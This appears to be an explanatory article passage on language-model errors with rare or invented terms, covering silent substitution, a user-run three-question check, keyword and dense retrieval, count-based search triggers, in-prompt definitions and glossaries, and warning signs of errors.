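Measuring this substitution directly would require counting how often a model asked about one term describes another. Few studies come close to doing this. The closest is probably Mo and colleagues' check of answers about invented drugs, which found that nearly a third of the answers contained only claims about real drugs.

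Jung and Gonen (2026) explicitly name silent substitution in *PhantomBench*. They built 62,411 plausible but non-existent terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones, and kept only those that never occur in Dolma. In their example of substitution, a model asked about "deathinducing excitation" answers about the "death-inducing signaling complex", a real group of proteins. They do not report how often this happens, because their test records only whether a model declines to answer.

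Their results do show how often this replacement could happen. The table gives the share of questions about non-existent terms that a model answered as if the term were real.

| Model | "Does this term exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

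Most of these models usually identified a term as doubtful when the question raised that possibility, but were far more likely to explain it when the question assumed it existed. The last column includes pure inventions and guesses from the parts of a word, so it does not measure how often the models substituted a familiar term. It may also miss some substitutions, because the judging model was instructed to count a reply to a revised question as declining to answer.

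Invented terms are a reasonable stand-in for rare ones when measuring how often models decline to answer. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of term, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented terms correlated at 0.78 with the rate for real terms that occur at most 15 times in Dolma, but at only 0.31 with the rate for common terms.

Open corrections are not always reliable either. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers in which a model had declined. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about a related term, and 11 of those 23 answers contained something false. But the user at least knew that the subject had changed.

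### A three-question test

A user can check for substitution by asking three questions in separate conversations. Pentostatin, for example, is a drug for hairy cell leukaemia, a rare blood cancer, but its name resembles those of the much better-known statins, such as pravastatin, which lower cholesterol.

1. Ask about the rare term: what is pentostatin mainly used to treat?
2. Ask the same about its familiar neighbour: what is pravastatin mainly used to treat?
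3. Ask about the rare term again with a definition: pentostatin blocks adenosine deaminase, an enzyme that some white blood cells need. What is it mainly used to treat?

The model has probably substituted a familiar term for the unfamiliar one if its first two answers match and the third differs. In this example, the answers would be "high cholesterol" twice, then "hairy cell leukaemia".

| First answer matches | Likely explanation |
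|---|---|
| The second only | Substitution |
| The third only | No sign of substitution by this neighbour |
| Both | The terms share this property, or the definition did not help |
| Neither | An ordinary error, a guess or a different neighbour |

The question must have a different answer for each of the two terms, and the definition must not contain the answer. A question with many possible answers is better than a yes-or-no question, where two answers often match by chance. Using several questions is better still. If a mistaken answer would match the familiar term's answer by chance 20% of the time, three independent mistakes would all match only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Mistakes about related terms are rarely independent, so the true figure would be higher.

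Asking the model to define the term can help locate the error. If it describes pentostatin, a chemotherapy drug, as a statin, it probably misread the name. If it defines the term correctly but uses it wrongly, the failure was more likely in recall. Searching the output for the exact term is enough to detect substitution in the model's writing.

The test is an illustration, not an established method. Its main weakness is that the user has to guess which familiar term might have replaced the rare one. Good candidates are terms that look or sound like the rare term, share a prefix or suffix with it, or are the best-known members of the same group.

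## Detecting and reducing errors on rare terms

A user or developer can search for text about a rare term, define it in the prompt, or replace it with more common words. These remedies take effort, so it helps to know which answers are likely to be wrong.

### Why keyword search suits rare terms

Retrieval, in which a program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, can help most with the terms a model recalls worst. A model may barely learn a term that occurs ten times in its training text, but a search index lists every document that contains the term. If only ten documents in a million contain it, the search narrows to those ten. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval largely eliminated the drop in accuracy on rare facts.

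Keyword search gives rare words more weight through the inverse document frequency (IDF). *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) gives the formula as

IDF(t) = log(N / df(t)),

where N is the number of documents and df(t) is the number that contain the term t. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 10 has an IDF of log₁₀ 100,000 = 5, and a word found in 100,000 has an IDF of log₁₀ 10 = 1. A match on the rare word counts five times as much.

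The most common keyword method, BM25, also considers how often a word occurs in each document. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) uses it to search British medical guidelines. A document's score is the sum, over the words in the query, of

IDF × f(k₁ + 1) / [f + k₁(1 − b + b × length / average length)],

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and k₁ and b are adjustable settings. For a document of average length, with k₁ at a typical 1.2, the factor after the IDF is 1 for one occurrence and 1.96 for ten, and it never exceeds 2.2. In the example above, a document that uses the common word ten times scores about 2, while one that uses the rare word once scores 5.

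Keyword search counts how often a term appears in the collection that the user searches, not in the model's training text. A disease name that is rare in general text may be common in a hospital's own guidelines, where it does less to narrow the search. Keyword search also misses pages that use another name, so a search for "ptosis" will not find a page that mentions only a drooping eyelid.

### How search by meaning can lose a rare name

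Dense retrieval can connect "ptosis" with "drooping eyelid". A neural network turns the question and each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's. But one vector represents a whole passage, so small details can be lost. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a vector often records the type of thing a name refers to without distinguishing that name from similar ones.

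In an example from *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the dense retriever Contriever ranked a passage about John X of Antioch first for the question of where John XIX was born. John XIX was a medieval pope born in Rome, and John X is a living patriarch born in Syria. A model that reads this passage correctly may still give the wrong birthplace, so silent substitution can happen before the model begins its answer.

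*Latent Terms* (2026) extracted word-like features from dense retrievers and ranked documents well by applying BM25 to those features. This suggests that these retrievers sometimes encode distinctions that the usual vector comparison doesn't use.

Zhang and colleagues tried to solve the problem by training Contriever further on questions about little-known subjects, which they generated from Wikidata. They kept only the questions whose text a second model could reconstruct from Contriever's vector, because they expected these to be easier to learn. The table shows how often the top ten passages contained the answer to questions from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects.

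| Search method | Rare subjects | Intermediate | Frequent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed, a larger dense retriever | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| Contriever with random extra questions | 66.8% | 70.0% | 82.7% |
| Contriever with selected extra questions (RPDR) | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

BM25 beat the existing dense retrievers on rare subjects and lost to them on frequent ones. After extra training, a dense retriever beat BM25 on rare subjects. It gained 22 points over Contriever, with more than 14 coming from training on any questions about obscure subjects and nearly 8 from the selection step. Some of the gain may come from practice with the question format, since the researchers generated the training and test questions in much the same way. On a second collection, EntityQuestions, the gain on rare subjects was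 about 12 points, and the best existing dense retrievers roughly equalled BM25.

Better retrieval improved answers about rare subjects. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, answered 22.7% of PopQA's questions about them correctly without retrieval, 30.5% with passages from BM25 and 41.4% with passages from RPDR. On frequent subjects, however, BM25's passages lowered its accuracy from 50.3% to 42.6%. Poor search results can evidently cause a model to get facts wrong that it would otherwise recall.

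The researchers examined 50 of RPDR's failures and found that 72% involved names with complicated forms or unusual characters. They trained a classifier to send each question to either BM25 or RPDR, which raised the success rate on rare PopQA subjects from 74.5% to 79.1%.

Choosing between keyword and dense search for each query does not always work. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested searches for the program files that a described change would affect. None of their classifiers or language-model judges could predict which method would do better. Combining the two rankings beat either method alone, including on 539 queries set aside for a final test.

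A common way to combine rankings, which the silicon-detector framework also uses, gives each passage the score

w₁ / (60 + keyword rank) + w₂ / (60 + dense rank),

where w₁ and w₂ are weights. If both weights are 1, a passage that keyword search ranks first and dense search ranks fiftieth scores 0.0255. A passage that both rank twentieth scores 0.0250. An exact match on a rare name can therefore stay near the top even when dense search nearly misses it.

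### Deciding when to search

Searching for every question takes time and can add misleading passages. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) decides when a model should search based on how often names appear in the training text of OLMo 2. If the names in a question appear fewer than 1,000 times on average, the program searches Wikipedia. It then checks each sentence of the answer. If a sentence connects two names that never occur near each other in the training text, the program searches again and the model rewrites the sentence.

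On 1,000 questions that require several facts, the smallest model tested, an OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, answered 20.1% correctly without searching, 23.7% with one search per question and 32.7% with the count-based method. The best method that used the model's own uncertainty reached 25.3%. Removing the count-based method's check on pairs of names lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, and removing its check on single names lowered it by 2.5. This agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that the count for a pair matters more than the count for either name.

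The count-based method had its largest advantage on the rarest names. For names that occurred at most ten times, it beat answering without a search by 10 to 17 points. Two methods that searched when the model seemed uncertain did barely better than not searching. The counts also worked for models whose training text is not public. GPT-5-chat's accuracy rose from 50.1% to 59.7%, which supports using an open collection as a proxy for the undisclosed text.

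The first check can miss a rare name because it averages frequencies. If one name occurs 10 times and another a million times, the average is about 500,000, so the check does not trigger a search. Different names for the same thing cause the opposite error, an unnecessary search. For example, the training text may connect a person with "New York City" but never use "NYC" near that person's name. Min and colleagues accept this error because it usually does less harm than a false answer.

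In the same study, GPT-4.1 scored lower with OpenAI's own web search tool than without it, falling from 54.7% to 42.9% on one set of questions and from 40.1% to 8.9% on another. Min and colleagues blame noisy search results. The scoring may also have contributed, because it required an exact match, so a correct answer in a full sentence would fail. These models date from 2025, and the questions tested combinations of facts, not rare terms. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of current web-connected models on rare terms.

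### Definitions in the prompt

A definition can supply what the model lacks if it comes from a reliable source. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, created vocabularies for a fictional trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were invented, some were common words with new meanings, and some kept their usual meanings. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 multiple-choice questions about the terms.

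| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.9% |
| The model's own, written without the source | 70.8% |
| Another explanation that a model wrote from the source | 94.9% |
| The source's own definition | 96.6% |

The model's own definitions corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Asking a model to define a term can therefore reveal a misunderstanding, but it does little to correct one.

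Definitions helped less in real commercial contracts. They raised accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%, correcting 163 wrong answers but making 83 correct ones wrong. Some contract definitions depend on other text, such as an exhibit missing from the file. Faulty questions may also explain some of the remaining errors, because models wrote the answer keys. When two other models checked 20 keys from each set, both accepted 18 of the keys for the fictional vocabularies but only 13 for the contracts.

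A model given a definition must also apply it. On 1,244 human-written questions that gave a word a new meaning, GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. The strongest current models seem to have much less trouble with redefined words than 2024 models had on MMLU-SR, although that test was harder in other ways.

### Glossaries for low-frequency words

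Explaining every word in a long text makes the prompt long, so it would help to know which words most need explaining. In *SLoW*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models dictionary entries only for the less frequent words in a sentence, which made up a little over half of all the entries. They tested translation in 100 languages and took word frequencies from wordfreq instead of the models' training text.

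Dictionary entries for low-frequency words improved translation more than the same number of entries for high-frequency words. They gave better scores in all 100 languages when GPT-4o-mini translated into English, and in 81 to 99 languages for the other five combinations of model and translation direction. In most cases, the complete dictionary gave better scores than the low-frequency entries alone.

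This evidence is weaker than it looks because ChatGPT produced the dictionaries from a prompt that apparently included both the source sentence and the reference translation used for scoring. In one example, the output matched the reference almost word for word, including "transported" and "subsequently". Entries for rare words would then reveal the wording a model is least likely to choose by itself, which would exaggerate the advantage of those entries. Explaining the rarest words first is still sensible, but this study does not show how much it helps.

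Wrong dictionary entries can also introduce errors. *Training with Ciphers to Enhance In-Context Terminology Learning* (Malu, Malu and Sarawagi, 2026) tested a method that inserts dictionary translations directly into the source sentence. The automatically built Nepali dictionary translated the name Kusum as "shivasgirl", and the model copied this into its translation.

### Training a model to use the terms it is given

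A model may fail to use the right translation of a term even when the prompt contains it. Malu and colleagues tested this with prompts that contained up to five translated sentences before the one to translate. One sentence in Mizo, a language of north-eastern India, was about faith in Jehovah's forgiveness. An example in the prompt contained the same Mizo word stem, *ngaihdam*, and its translation, "forgiveness". A model with ordinary training on such prompts produced the fluent sentence "They have faith in Jehovah and in his purpose", which leaves out forgiveness.

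Their method, published in October 2026, makes copying from the prompt necessary during training:

1. Choose example sentences that share a rare word with the correct translation.
2. Shuffle the letters of that word in both places, so that "forgiveness" might become "vensifogers".
3. Train the model to produce the translation with the shuffled word, which it can find only in the examples.
4. Gradually return to normal words, so that the model does not learn to write nonsense.

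After this training, the model translated the Mizo sentence as "They have a firm faith in Jehovah's forgiveness." It left out an opening clause about repentance, as the ordinary version had.

Malu and colleagues tested four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in seven translation directions. They measured the share of rare words in the examples that appeared in the output. The method raised this share by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points over ordinary training, and overall translation scores generally rose slightly. With OLMo 3, for instance, the share for Tamil rose from 59.9% to 70.9%.

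In all five combinations of model and language where the researchers tested the parts separately, choosing examples that share a rare word produced more than half of the improvement, and shuffling letters produced less than half. When they replaced a word in the examples with a synonym, the new method made the model use the synonym more often, which suggests that it was using the examples instead of recalling the usual translation. They note that the method is unnecessary when a good bilingual glossary exists. They did not test larger models, which may already use the examples more reliably.

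### Replacing or adding words

Rewording a question can help when a model knows the idea but not the term. Lu and colleagues measured a gain of about 8 points on grade-school mathematics, although that figure is uncertain. But rewording loses precision when, for example, "uterine carcinosarcoma" becomes "womb cancer".

Common wording can also make the right document harder to find. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) tested searches of agricultural advice. Farmers described symptoms such as yellow leaves, while the documents named the disease, such as Tungro virus. Only 3.5% of the names in the correct documents appeared in the farmers' questions, and dense search put the right document in its top ten for 9.3% of those questions. For safety questions, which used exact chemical codes and crop varieties, its accuracy was 97%. Dense search can therefore work better with exact terms than with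 ordinary words.

Adding words to a search query may be safer than replacing them. In Xue and colleagues' code searches, a language model read each query and added likely names of functions, files and errors. For one set of queries, this raised the ranking score of BM25, a keyword search method, from 0.498 to 0.613 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.532 for dense search. Adding prose without such names made no difference. The model may have seen some of the programs in training, so its guesses might be worse for a company's private code.

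Keeping the rare term and adding a short description should also work in a question to a model. A user who asks about "uterine carcinosarcoma, a rare and aggressive cancer of the womb" gives the model familiar words without losing the exact diagnosis. A term that the model supplies needs checking, because the same symptom can have many causes. If a user describes a plant's yellow leaves and the model names the wrong disease, a search for that name will still find convincing pages about the disease.

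### Warning signs

Wu and Xiao compared several possible warning signs on 456 of their questions about fictional vocabularies. They scored each sign by its AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Warning sign | All questions | Common words with new meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among ten answers | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Low stated confidence | 0.62 | 0.46 |
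| Frequency or rarity of the term, whichever did better | 0.54 | not reported |

None of these reliably shows whether a single answer is safe. Repeating the question fails because models often repeat their mistakes. Of 229 wrong answers in the full set of 761 questions, 93 (41%) were the same in all ten repetitions. Taking the most common of the ten answers still left 142 wrong.

The test makes it harder to predict errors from word rarity, because it deliberately includes common words with unusual meanings. Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.2% of questions about those words wrong, compared with 25.3% for invented words and 14.8% for words with their usual meaning. A frequency count can detect an unfamiliar word, but not when a common word is used in an unusual way. For ordinary quiz questions, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues also found that training-data counts were a weak predictor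 of errors, less useful than the probability the model assigned to its answer.

Results for groups of questions look much stronger. In the translations of Galen, the share of rare words in a passage correlated closely with the quality of its translation. Across groups of medical and biological codes, more consistent answers were associated with higher accuracy. Such measures can identify the documents or topics that need an expert's attention. Min and colleagues' results show that rarity is also useful for deciding when to search, since a needless search does little harm.

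A model's stated confidence is more useful when the model has a definition of the term. Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a model that gives a confidence score with each answer. On the contract questions, the AUROC of that score rose from 0.64 without a definition to 0.87 with one. The definition also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so better confidence scores may not explain the whole improvement. Confidence scores are probably least reliable when the model lacks a definition, which is when users most need a warning.

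### Whether models ask about unknown terms

The simplest safeguard would be for a model to ask what a term means. Most of the available evidence concerns a different problem, ambiguous requests, in which the words are familiar but the user's intended meaning is unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when they are just given the question to answer. Adding retrieved passages made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. A search that returns passages about the wrong John could therefore also make the model less likely to check which John the user meant.

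*ClarEval* (2026) tested programming assistants on requests with ambiguous terms. When the assistant had only one turn, its most common failure was to choose a likely meaning without saying so. For example, it might take "clean up" the data to mean deleting incomplete rows. Some assistants asked questions that were too vague to help, such as whether the user could provide more details.

A model may be even less likely to ask about an unknown term, because it may not detect that anything is missing. Wu and Xiao did not let their models ask for clarification, decline to answer or search. Until someone tests this directly, it is safer to ask the model first whether the term exists. Most models in *PhantomBench* handled that question much better than a request for the term's meaning. The three-question test can then check for a particular substitution.
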